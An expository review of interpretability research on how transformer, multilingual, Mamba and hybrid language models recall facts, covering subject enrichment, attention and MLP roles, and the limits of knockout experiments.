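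This makes simple copying unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A few very poor ranks can raise an average considerably, so the typical rank may have been much better than 999.5. Also, the subject's vector may contain "Apple" in a form that the logit lens can't decode, and attention may only convert it into one that the lens can.

Geva and colleagues separately tested whether extraction depends on enrichment. They saved the subject's vectors from an early layer, such as layer 5, and gave them to the attention sublayers in all later layers. An attention sublayer in layer 30 would receive the layer 5 vectors for "Beats Music", without anything the layers in between had added. If attention needed only the name, this should make little difference.

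Replacing the subject's vectors in late layers with ones from early layers lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. A mismatch between late-layer attention and early-layer vectors can't easily account for the whole drop, because the same replacement had a weaker effect when applied to the words outside the subject. The relation's vectors seem to be ready very early. In GPT-2 XL, the extraction rate was about 5% with their initial vectors and 59% with their vectors after a single layer.

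### Associations inside the attention heads

Some extractions survived even when attention received subject vectors from early layers, which suggests that the attention heads themselves contain associations. Geva and colleagues looked for them in each head's learned matrix, Wʰ, by translating both its input and its output into tokens:

G = E · Wʰ · Eᵀ

Here E is the model's table of token vectors, with one row per token. The result G is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "iPod" shows which tokens the head makes more likely when it takes information from "iPod". For one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, the tokens with the highest values in that row include "Macintosh", "Mac" and "Apple".

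For each extraction, the researchers checked whether a head ranked the answer among the top ten tokens for any part of the subject's name. They found such a head for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads, which the researchers call "knowledge hubs", each extracted the answer for at least 10% of prompts, and their strongest associations covered hundreds of facts.

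These findings are evidence against the common view that only MLPs store facts, but for most extractions the method found no matching association in a head. The method is approximate because it uses the initial vector for "iPod", whereas a head in layer 37 receives a vector that 36 layers have already changed. Some associations may appear only in the enriched vector, and others visible in the table may play no part in an actual prediction.

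Some of these associations also may not count as knowledge about the subject. For Philippus van Limborch, the matching token was "van", which one head associates with "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". One of the seven most active heads links "Hiro" to "Japanese", "oglu" to "Turkish", "von" to "German", and "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish".

An association between "iPod" and "Apple" could reasonably be part of a stored fact. But "Sven" can't identify a particular person, and the three nationalities associated with it seem to reflect where the name is common. If the model uses this head to predict that someone called Sven is Swedish, it is relying on name bias. Geva and colleagues count both kinds of association as factual, so the 30.2% and 39.3% include an unknown number of name cues.

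When a head extracts "Swedish" from the name "Sven", the answer comes from the subject's position through attention in the upper layers. Blocking attention to the subject would lower the probability of "Swedish", so the prediction would look like recall on the measures used in the other experiments.

### What the design left open

In nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL prompts, no attention sublayer ranked the answer first. Some of these may still follow the three steps, since several sublayers could each contribute to the answer without any one ranking it first. In others, an MLP at the final token extracted the answer instead. Geva and colleagues put this group at 10.2%. If that is a share of the whole sample, about a fifth of all prompts would have no extraction at all. They did not examine whether these prompts have anything in common, such as a less familiar subject or wording that makes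 the answer easy to guess.

The study also treats every correct answer as a recalled fact, but Saynova and colleagues later estimated that fewer than half of the GPT-2 XL prompts are good candidates for recall. The 60% drop and the 68.2% extraction rate are therefore averages over an unknown mix of recalled answers and answers reached in other ways.

Finally, the sample contains only correct answers, so it can't show whether the three steps are specific to recalling facts. If GPT-2 XL made BERT's mistake about Daniel Ceccaldi's native language, it might do so through the same steps, enriching his name with Italian associations in its early layers and extracting "Italian" in its upper ones. The experiments would have excluded that prompt because the answer was wrong.

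## Do attention heads or MLPs supply the answer at the final token?

At the final token in GPT-2 XL, attention sublayers ranked the model's answer first for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. These rates don't measure the full contribution of either type, because they leave out sublayers that raise the answer's score without ranking it first. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) measured these smaller contributions too, and found that attention heads and MLPs both supply part of the answer.

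In their additive account, several components each raise the scores of many possible next tokens, and the right answer gets the highest total score because it is the one token they all raise. They compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One process adds a point if the number is divisible by 2, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and the number passes if the total exceeds 1.5. Only multiples of 6 pass, although neither process tests for divisibility by 6.

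The same idea applies to the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". This table uses invented scores and simplifies the model to two sources, one that responds to the subject and one that responds to the relation.

| Token | Subject source | Relation source | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rome | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| France | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The subject source ranks Rome first and the relation source ranks France first, but Italy has the highest sum because only Italy scores on both. If these were the only tokens in the vocabulary, the softmax would give Italy a probability of 69%.

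The real ranking has a similar pattern. In Pythia-2.8b, the study's main model, Italy ranked first for this prompt, followed by Albania, which has little to do with the Colosseum, and Rome, which isn't a country.

### Splitting a score into contributions

To find out where such scores come from, Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution. Because the final vector is a sum, each token's score can be split into the contributions of individual components. Leaving out some details of normalization:

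score(Italy) = Σ_c (o_c · u_Italy) / s

Here o_c is what component c adds at the final token, u_Italy is the output layer's vector for "Italy", and s is a scaling factor from the last normalization step. A component can be a single attention head or an MLP sublayer. This calculation applies the logit lens to one component, except that the researcher keeps the score for "Italy" instead of checking which token ranks highest.

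An attention head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues also split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from. For the Colosseum prompt, head 22 in layer 23 added 0.96 to the score of "Italy" from the subject's tokens and 0.30 from the relation's tokens.

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the final scores. If a head supplies information that a later MLP turns into the answer, it attributes the answer to the MLP.

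The researchers applied the method to 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. They kept only prompts where the right attribute was among the model's top ten predictions, and it usually ranked first. For each prompt, they listed other attributes of the subject, such as "Rome", and other possible answers to the relation, such as "France", to see what else each component promoted.

### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

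Chughtai and colleagues define a subject head as one whose contribution from the subject's tokens, for a given relation, is on average more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens. These heads promote the subject's attributes even when the prompt asks for something else. For example, a subject head promotes "basketball" for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

To see what such heads extract, the researchers applied them directly to the vector at the subject's last token. Head 2 in layer 17 produced "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman" for the Colosseum, which helps explain why Rome ranks so high. Another head produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum.

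Relation heads have the opposite ratio, and they promote plausible answers largely regardless of the subject. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the strongest one promoted "England", "Netherlands", "France" and "Germany", along with general words such as "territory". To test whether these heads depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five between prompts about different subjects. For sports, this didn't harm performance on average. For countries, the right answer did not become less probable on average, although its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

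Popovič and Färber trained simple classifiers to tell five relations apart using what the attention heads in four Llama and Qwen models add just before the answer. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time, but only about 65% when they were given only the part that came from the subject's last token. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore seems to come from other tokens, though a classifier's success doesn't prove that the model uses the same information.

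Mixed heads fall between the two ratios and take substantial contributions from both places. Some specialize in a topic and can produce irrelevant answers. Head 8 in layer 26 promoted "Rome" for the Colosseum and "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower. For the Taj Mahal, it also promoted "Paris", though much more weakly, and "India" ranked about 22,600th in the head's contribution from the subject.

### What the MLPs add

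At the final token, the MLPs behave much like relation heads but promote a wider range of answers. They promoted much the same answers for different subjects. They gave the correct attribute no special boost, and it often ranked quite low. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the top three tokens in their summed output were "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia".

Over the whole dataset, MLPs contributed 30% of the right answer's score, mixed heads 27%, relation heads 24% and subject heads 18%. These shares leave out several components that lower the score. To test how much each source matters, the researchers removed its direct contribution to the final scores and measured how much the loss increased. Loss is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. The table shows three of the relations.

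| Prompt wording | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For "is in the country of", the normal loss of 0.51 corresponds to a typical probability of about 60%, which would fall to about 17% without the subject heads' direct contribution. Every source matters for this relation, but the sports row shows that subject heads can matter very little when mixed heads also extract information from the subject.

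The categories are partly a matter of convention, since a head with a ratio of 9 counts as mixed and one with a ratio of 11 doesn't. The prompts also favor common one-word answers such as countries and sports, which make individual components easier to interpret.

### Subject information in the relation's tokens

Splitting a head's contribution by token does not always separate information about the subject from information about the relation. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that attended only to the relation's tokens but still promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. The words "plays the sport of" are the same in both prompts, so those tokens must have picked up information about the player.

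The researchers tested this with attention knockout, blocking the relation's tokens from attending to the subject. The head then promoted the same set of sports for every player, no longer favoring the right one. So without the block, some information about the subject had reached the relation's tokens first, and the head took it from those tokens.

A similar test on mixed heads gave weaker results. The researchers blocked attention to the subject from all of the relation's tokens except the last, then checked where the right answer ranked in each head's contribution from the relation. The answer dropped in 11 of the 18 combinations of head and prompt, stayed in place in 4 and rose in 3. For the Colosseum, "Italy" fell from first to 16th place in one head and from first to 78th in another. The average drop was 167 places, but it is only 9 if one case is excluded.

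This indirect path could account for some of the extractions that survived in GPT-2 XL when the final token couldn't attend to the subject.

### Does the relation select an attribute or only add to it?

Geva and colleagues proposed that information about the relation at the final token determines which attribute attention extracts from the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few heads that work this way. One, for example, attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city. In their account, the subject heads extract several attributes whatever the relation is, and the relation's contribution determines which one the model predicts.

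More recent evidence gives selection a larger role. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied four models with 7–8 billion parameters, using facts that change over time, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 or 2020. They chose the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject changed most when the relation changed, compared with when the year changed. Removing what these heads took from the subject's last token changed the top prediction for 52–67% of prompts. Removing contributions of similar size from random heads in the same layers changed it for only 8–12%.

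Selection and addition can both occur in the same model. Niwa and colleagues found that information about the year affects the answer by two routes. It can pass through the subject's tokens first, or the final token can attend to the year directly. In three of the four models, the separate effects of these routes added up to within 5% of their combined effect. In the fourth, the sum was 7% below the combined effect.

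### A larger role for late MLPs

Other studies suggest that MLPs at the final token do more than promote every answer of the right type. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The capital of France is". Attention heads in layers 9 and 10 bring "France" to the final token, and the layer 10 MLP then shifts the running vector away from the country and toward "Paris". One of the heads produces some capitals itself.

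When Lv and colleagues applied the logit lens to this MLP's output alone, the country and its capital both had a probability of about zero. But adding that output to the running vector made the capital more likely than the country. The extraction rate for MLPs in GPT-2 XL may therefore understate their contribution.

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found a similar split between attention and MLPs when Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B list three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. Attention mainly brought the subject's name to the final token, and MLPs there promoted the answers. When Yan and Jia blocked the final token's attention to the subject, the MLPs promoted the answers less, so they were using information about the subject. However, attention itself also promoted answers, more clearly for cities than for songs or films, and models may handle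 questions with several right answers differently from ordinary fact prompts.

Niwa and colleagues tested the MLPs' role more directly by running a prompt about one year and adding, at the final token, the information that attention would have taken from a different year. This recovered 37–49% of the difference in preference between the two answers. When they kept the MLP outputs at the final token fixed, the same addition recovered at most 1%. Attention brought in the year, but the MLPs were needed to turn it into a preference for one team over another. *SCAN* (2026) also reports that middle and deep MLPs at the final token combine the relation with information about the subject.

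These results don't necessarily contradict the additive account. Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied what MLPs add directly to the scores, and they noted that for some relations the MLPs' indirect effect depends on the subject. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a small transformer can select the right attribute using an MLP with uniform attention, or using attention heads without an MLP, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which component supplies the answer.

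### When the subject contributes little

Suppose a model has almost no information about the Colosseum, so the subject source in the invented example shrinks to a fifth of its strength. Italy's total falls to 2.4 and Rome's to 0.5, while France stays at 2.5 and becomes the top answer. The model would still complete the sentence with a country. If the relation source had slightly favored Italy over France, the answer would have been right. In both cases the prompt's wording would decide the answer, which is what prompt bias would look like.

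This is an inference from the additive account, and Chughtai and colleagues did not test it, though their measurements support parts of it. Relation heads and MLPs together contributed 54% of the right answer's score, and both promoted similar answers for different subjects. But the model ranked the right attribute among its top ten predictions for every prompt in the dataset, so the study can't show how often a weak subject source leads to a wrong country.

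Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, provide partial support from Pythia-1B. For "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" only 7.9%. After the researchers kept only the strongest patterns in some of the MLP weights, "the" fell to 2.7% and "Spain" rose to 30.0%. The MLPs had been promoting a word that commonly follows "in" over "Spain". However, "the" is a generic word, so the result doesn't show that MLPs promote a particular wrong country.

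In an example from *ADAG* (2026) that is closer to the Colosseum case, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas (Austin). Changing the activity of a group of internal features labeled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Changing a group related to capital cities instead made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Interfering with the subject thus made other places more likely, while interfering with the relation produced the right state but not its capital. The example covers only one two-step question, so it illustrates the inference but does not establish it.

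Name bias would look different, because direct logit attribution would assign a cue in the subject's name to the subject tokens, as it would a stored fact.

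## Do other models move factual information in the same way?

Geva and colleagues described their three steps in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older transformers trained mostly on English text. Later studies repeated the experiments on newer transformers, multilingual models, and models that replace some or all of their attention with another mechanism.

### Subject enrichment in GPT, LLaMA and Qwen models

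Choe and colleagues compared 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model, they sampled 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. The DeepSeek models are LLaMA and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further using its larger R1 model.

They began with causal tracing, restoring attention or MLP outputs at the last token of a corrupted subject. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLP outputs had the strongest effect on the answer, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, early attention outputs also had a strong effect.

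The next test seemed to contradict this. Choe and colleagues, following Meng and colleagues, restored a clean vector at the subject's last token while keeping one sublayer's output corrupted, which they call severing. They severed each sublayer at the layers where its effect was most concentrated. For attention in the two Qwen-based models, this was the fourth layer. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

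| Model | Severing MLPs | Severing attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek model based on Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

Severing attention made the least difference in the two models where restoring it had seemed important. According to Choe and colleagues, this is because corrupting an MLP's output removes information directly, whereas attention can bring in the same information by several routes, so blocking one may change little.

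Choe and colleagues knocked out sublayers at the subject's last token and measured a looser version of the attributes rate, which also counts words similar in meaning to those on the subject's list. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the rate fell substantially when they removed early MLP outputs. In the two Qwen-based models, it also fell substantially when they removed early attention outputs. They consider the knockout a more reliable test of attention, and conclude that early attention contributes more than the MLPs do in Qwen-based models.

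The two tests differ in what they measure as well as in how thoroughly they block attention. Severing measures the probability of the answer, while the knockout measures how many related words the model produces. Early attention could be more necessary for a broad description of the subject than for one particular fact.

Other researchers have confirmed that early attention matters in Qwen, but not that it matters more than the MLPs. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied causal tracing to Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts. Attention had its strongest effect in about the first five layers, and MLPs had theirs in the middle layers at the subject's last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3-8B and found that early and middle MLPs had the main effect in both models, with a secondary effect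 from early attention in Qwen.

The difference between the model families remained when Choe and colleagues tested 100 sentences whose subjects are a single token. This counts against the explanation that early attention combines the pieces of a name, such as "Be", "ats" and "Music", because a single token leaves nothing to combine. They also compared the size of the MLPs, the number of attention heads, the type of attention, and the vocabulary, but none of these matched the pattern. For example, Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads and Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920, yet both rely on early attention, while GPT-2 XL has 1,200 and relies on MLPs.

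The DeepSeek models mostly behave like the models they are built on. The version based on LLaMA-3.1-8B relies on early MLPs, and the 14-billion-parameter version based on Qwen relies on both early attention and early MLPs. This suggests that the difference between the two versions predates DeepSeek's training. But models within a family don't always behave alike. GPT-2 Large showed a significant contribution from early attention in causal tracing, LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the knockout test, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

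### Multilingual models

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, tested three models in English and ten other languages. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are decoder-only transformers like GPT-2. The third, mT5 (3.7 billion), has an encoder that reads the whole prompt in both directions and a decoder that writes the answer. The decoder gets information from the encoder through cross-attention.

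The prompts came from a multilingual version of ParaRel, and for each model the researchers kept only the facts it completed correctly. This gave 2,332 English facts for EuroLLM but only six Japanese facts for XGLM, so they left out languages with too few examples for a given model.

In causal tracing, EuroLLM and mT5 showed the familiar effect of MLPs at the subject's last token. The effect appeared in EuroLLM's early layers and throughout mT5's encoder. XGLM did not show it, even in English.

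Fierro and colleagues then used attention knockout, blocking attention in about 18% of the layers at a time. In all three models, blocking attention to the subject hurt predictions most in the later layers, and the pattern was similar across languages. In GPT-2 XL, the rest of the prompt had mattered earlier than the subject, but this did not always hold in these models. In XGLM, the rest of the prompt mattered most in the early layers but remained important until the end, while in EuroLLM and mT5 its influence peaked twice, once early and once late.

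These words express the relation, but they also indicate which language the answer should be in, and attention knockout can't separate the two. Fierro and colleagues did so by copying the final token's vector from one prompt into another at the same layer. For example, they could take the vector from "The capital of France is" and insert it into "The language spoken in Germany is". There are two informative outcomes:

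- If the model predicts "Berlin", the vector contained the relation "capital of" but not yet an answer, so the model applied the relation to Germany.
- If the model predicts "Paris", the vector already contained the answer.

Results were typically like "Berlin" in layers before extraction and like "Paris" in later layers. This is stronger evidence than a knockout provides that the relation reaches the final token before the answer does. It also supports Geva and colleagues' proposal that the relation determines which attribute the model extracts, because the same vector produced the corresponding attribute of a different subject.

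In another version, the researchers inserted the vector from an English prompt about France's capital into a Spanish prompt about its official language. When the vector was inserted at some middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM often answered such prompts with the capital's Spanish name, "París". The vector had supplied the relation, but the Spanish prompt still determined the language. So in these two models, information about the relation arrives first, and information about the language follows shortly before extraction. In mT5, both seem to arrive at about the same time.

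Extraction also differed from that in GPT-2 XL, where attention ranks the answer first about twice as often as MLPs do. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLPs at the final token were also prominent in extraction. An MLP might rank the answer first only because attention has already extracted it, so Fierro and colleagues counted the cases where no earlier attention sublayer had done so. MLPs did extract the answer themselves in most languages, although attention dominated in English. In mT5, cross-attention did most of the extraction, peaking in decoder layers 19 and 22.

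Late MLPs can also influence the answer in models that aren't specifically multilingual. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The researchers corrupted the subject and restored the combined expert output of one layer at the final token. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over a chosen wrong one by about 2.5 in layer 44 of Qwen's 48 layers, and by about 1.6 in layer 19 of Mixtral's 32. A single expert accounted for about half of the gain in Qwen, while in Mixtral the gain depended on the pair of experts the model had selected. Like any restored state, the restored expert output may include information that attention had already brought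 from the subject.

### Models that read in both directions

In a decoder-only model, the causal mask makes the subject's last token the first position where the whole name is available. Masked diffusion models instead fill in blank positions over several steps, and every position can attend to every other. In "Beats Music is owned by", information can therefore flow from "Music" to "Beats", and from "is owned by" to both.

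Park and Jo nevertheless found that early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token also affect factual predictions in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. The effect was weaker and more spread out than in Llama and Qwen, even when they compared facts that the models predicted with similar confidence. In Dream, as in Qwen, early attention also had an effect, which makes sense because Dream's developers started from Qwen's parameters. The causal mask therefore can't be the only reason the subject's last token matters.

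Information about the subject also moves late in diffusion language models. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the information needed for a fact stays at the subject's tokens through most of the network and passes to the blank answer position in about layers 25–28.

### Knockout in a model without attention

Mamba models have no ordinary attention. They read a text one token at a time and keep a state of fixed size, which they update at every token. Leaving out some details, one channel of a Mamba layer works like this:

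hᵢ = Aᵢ · hᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ · uᵢ

yᵢ = Cᵢ · hᵢ

Here uᵢ is the input at token i, hᵢ is the state after processing it, and yᵢ is the output. Aᵢ controls how much of the old state remains, Bᵢ how the new token enters the state, and Cᵢ how the layer turns the state into the output.

These equations contain no direct connection between two tokens that a researcher could block. But replacing hᵢ₋₁ with its own formula, and repeating this back to the start of the text, gives each output as a sum over earlier inputs:

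yᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · uⱼ, for all j up to i

Mᵢⱼ = Cᵢ · Aᵢ · Aᵢ₋₁ · … · Aⱼ₊₁ · Bⱼ

The number Mᵢⱼ works like an attention weight. If every A is 0.5 and every B and C is 1, a token three positions back has a weight of 0.5³, or 0.125. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set Mᵢⱼ to zero to stop token i from receiving information from token j. Unlike in a transformer, removing one weight doesn't increase the others, because the weights don't have to add up to one. Mamba-2, a later version, has a similar matrix of weights, so the same method applies. The knockout leaves other parts of the layer unchanged, including a short convolution that mixes neighboring tokens.

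Endy and colleagues compared Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba with GPT-2 on 672 CounterFact prompts that all the models completed correctly. They blocked information flow between tokens in nine layers at a time. In every model, blocking flow from the subject to the final token in the later middle layers clearly reduced the probability of the right answer. The same dependence appeared in three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral.

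GPT-2 depended on the relation's words mainly in the very early layers, whereas the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the relation at progressively later layers first lowered the answer's probability and then sharply raised it. Unlike GPT-2, the Mamba models did not depend strongly on the first token of the prompt.

Strangely, blocking the final token's flow from itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, however low it had been before. The probability also rose markedly in Falcon-Mamba. Endy and colleagues don't explain this result. Because the model had already ranked the correct answer first for every prompt, the experiment can't show whether the knockout raises the probability of correct answers specifically or of whichever answer the model ranks first. Testing prompts that the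 model gets wrong would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Feature knockout

A Mamba layer has many features (channels), and some forget faster than others. Endy and colleagues used this difference to block only part of the information passing between two tokens. They called the slowest-forgetting third of the features "context-dependent" and the fastest-forgetting third "context-independent", then blocked each group separately.

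Blocking the slow features between the subject and the final token did nearly as much damage as blocking all the features, while blocking only the fast ones had little or no effect. A fast feature can hardly transmit a subject's identity across several words because its state decays too quickly. If a feature keeps 90% of its state at each token, 59% remains after five tokens, but if it keeps 20%, only 0.03% remains.

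The result indicates which features to examine for information about the subject, but not what those features contain. They could contain a stored birthplace or only the information that a name sounds Swedish.

### Models that mix attention and recurrence

Many recent open models, including Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0, are hybrids. Most of their layers are recurrent and keep a fixed-size state, as in Mamba, and the rest use ordinary attention. In 2026, several groups studied how the two kinds of layer contribute to retrieving information. They mostly used facts stated in the prompt, so their results apply only indirectly to facts learned in training.

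In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had a model read a small dictionary, then deleted either its attention memory or its recurrent state before asking for an entry. Qwen3.5-4B answered 89% of the questions correctly with only the attention memory and none with only the recurrent state. The pattern reversed when the text contained an instruction to answer in a certain language, which the model followed 70% of the time with only the recurrent state and 1% of the time with only the attention memory.

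The recurrent state did keep a general impression of the text. The model read a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then had to decide whether a related but absent word, such as "sleep", had been on it. With only the recurrent state, it wrongly answered yes 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3.5, where attention contributes more to answering questions from a text and recurrence contributes more to predicting ordinary text.

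Recurrent layers can also help attention find the right item. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary and asked for the value of one key. They then replaced the output of three recurrent layers at the final token with the output from a prompt about a different key, and the model gave that other key's value in 99% of cases. The recurrent layers had determined what the next attention layer would look for, much as information about the relation does in Geva and colleagues' account.

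Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar arrangement for questions that take two steps, such as where a ball is, given that it belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. In several hybrids, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward and attention layers turned it into "garden". In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of this conversion on one task, although only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. In four of seven hybrids, however, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also retrieve information from their own state.

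Zeng and colleagues give one reason not to extend these results to stored facts. They removed the upper layers of Qwen3.5-9B and tested what remained. Dictionary lookup failed completely until they included layer 19, an attention layer, whereas scores on six general benchmarks rose gradually with depth. With 24 of the 32 layers, the model retained 94% of its lookup performance but only 47% of its benchmark performance. The benchmarks also test reasoning, so the gap doesn't directly measure factual recall. For a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", the model itself has to supply the association with Apple, and these experiments don't establish whether attention or recurrent layers do this in a hybrid model.

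### What the models have in common

The most general finding is that the final token needs information about the subject in the middle or later layers. This was found with attention knockout or its equivalent in GPT-2, Llama 3, Mistral, the multilingual models and Mamba. An important early or middle stage at the subject's last token is also common, though XGLM is an exception. The sublayers responsible for enrichment, the timing of the relation and the role of MLPs in extraction all vary, sometimes within a model family or between languages in the same model.

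These findings do not establish that the models recall facts in the same way, because the main studies selected prompts that were answered correctly without removing those a heuristic could explain. Their selection rules may have favored such prompts. Endy and colleagues required every model they compared to be right, which favors easy questions, including those where the name suggests the answer. Fierro and colleagues filtered out trivial examples but accepted a fact if the model completed any one of several wordings correctly, so a guess that worked for only one wording could enter the sample. Name bias also depends on information from the subject, so it could produce the most general finding too. Saynova and colleagues addressed this problem by testing recall, heuristics and guesswork separately in Llama 2 and GPT-2 XL.

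## What can a knockout experiment miss or distort?

If blocking the final token's attention to "Beats Music" lowers the probability of "Apple" by 60%, the size of that drop depends partly on how much the model relied on that path. It also depends on whether the information had another route, how later layers respond, and how confident the model was to begin with. These other factors matter most when researchers compare drops between groups of prompts, which they have to do to tell recall from heuristics.

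### Information that has already left the subject

Attention knockout blocks only the direct path from "Beats Music" to the final token, so information about Beats Music can still reach the final token through "owned". The relation head that promoted the right sport without attending to the player's name received information about the player by the same kind of indirect path.

Leakage can hide a dependence completely. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. They found no direct flow from the video and audio tokens to the final token. However, the probability of the answer fell when they blocked the question's tokens from attending to the video and audio in the middle layers, and also when they blocked the final token from attending to the question in late layers. The information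 had passed through the question's tokens, so a researcher who tested only the direct path might have concluded that the model ignored the video.

Geva and colleagues point out that if removing a connection harms the prediction, the connection is critical even if some information leaks through other routes. Leakage therefore makes drops too small but doesn't explain large ones. Blocking the connection across a window of layers reduces leakage, but information can still take the detour through "owned". A very wide window also shows only roughly where the information flows, since 21 layers cover nearly half of GPT-2 XL.

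A better remedy is to block each part of the suspected route separately, as Suharitdamrong and colleagues did. The most thorough version blocks attention to the subject, in every layer, from all positions after it. Since only attention moves information between positions, nothing about the subject can reach the final token. This shows whether the prediction depends on the subject at all, but not which route the information takes.

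### Later layers that compensate

A model's later layers can also make up for a removed component, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts and Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced one layer's output at the final token with its output from other prompts and measured all the contributions again.

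When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer, the answer's score in most cases fell by less than the layer had contributed. It should have fallen by at least that much, and by more if later layers relied on the removed layer's output. In the examples they show, a later attention layer contributed more after the removal than before, which they named the Hydra effect.

Late MLPs compensated differently. In the intact model, they often lowered the score of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing an attention layer that had added 2.0 to the score of "Apple" would lower the score by only about 0.6.

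Compensation may affect attention knockout less than the 70% figure would imply. McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time. A nine-layer knockout window may include the attention layer that would have compensated, and so block that layer's access to the subject too. But the knockout doesn't remove the MLPs at the final token or the attention layers above the window, and either could still compensate.

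Compensation also occurs outside factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several models as the models processed ordinary text. The rest of the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's score.

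One cause is the normalization step before the output layer, which divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the right token's score as:

change = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · change in the head's contribution

Here S is the divisor before the removal and S′ is the divisor after it. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and S is 2% larger than S′. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.306, so the score falls by about 0.11 rather than 0.3. The smaller divisor offsets nearly two-thirds of the expected fall, even though no later component has responded to the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair, but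 treat this as a rough figure.

They see self-repair as a limited problem for researchers who only want to find the important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out after partial compensation. Comparing recall with heuristics is harder because it depends on how much the probability drops. If blocking the subject lowers the probability by 60% for one group of prompts and by 30% for another, the second group may have relied less on the subject, or later layers may have compensated more.

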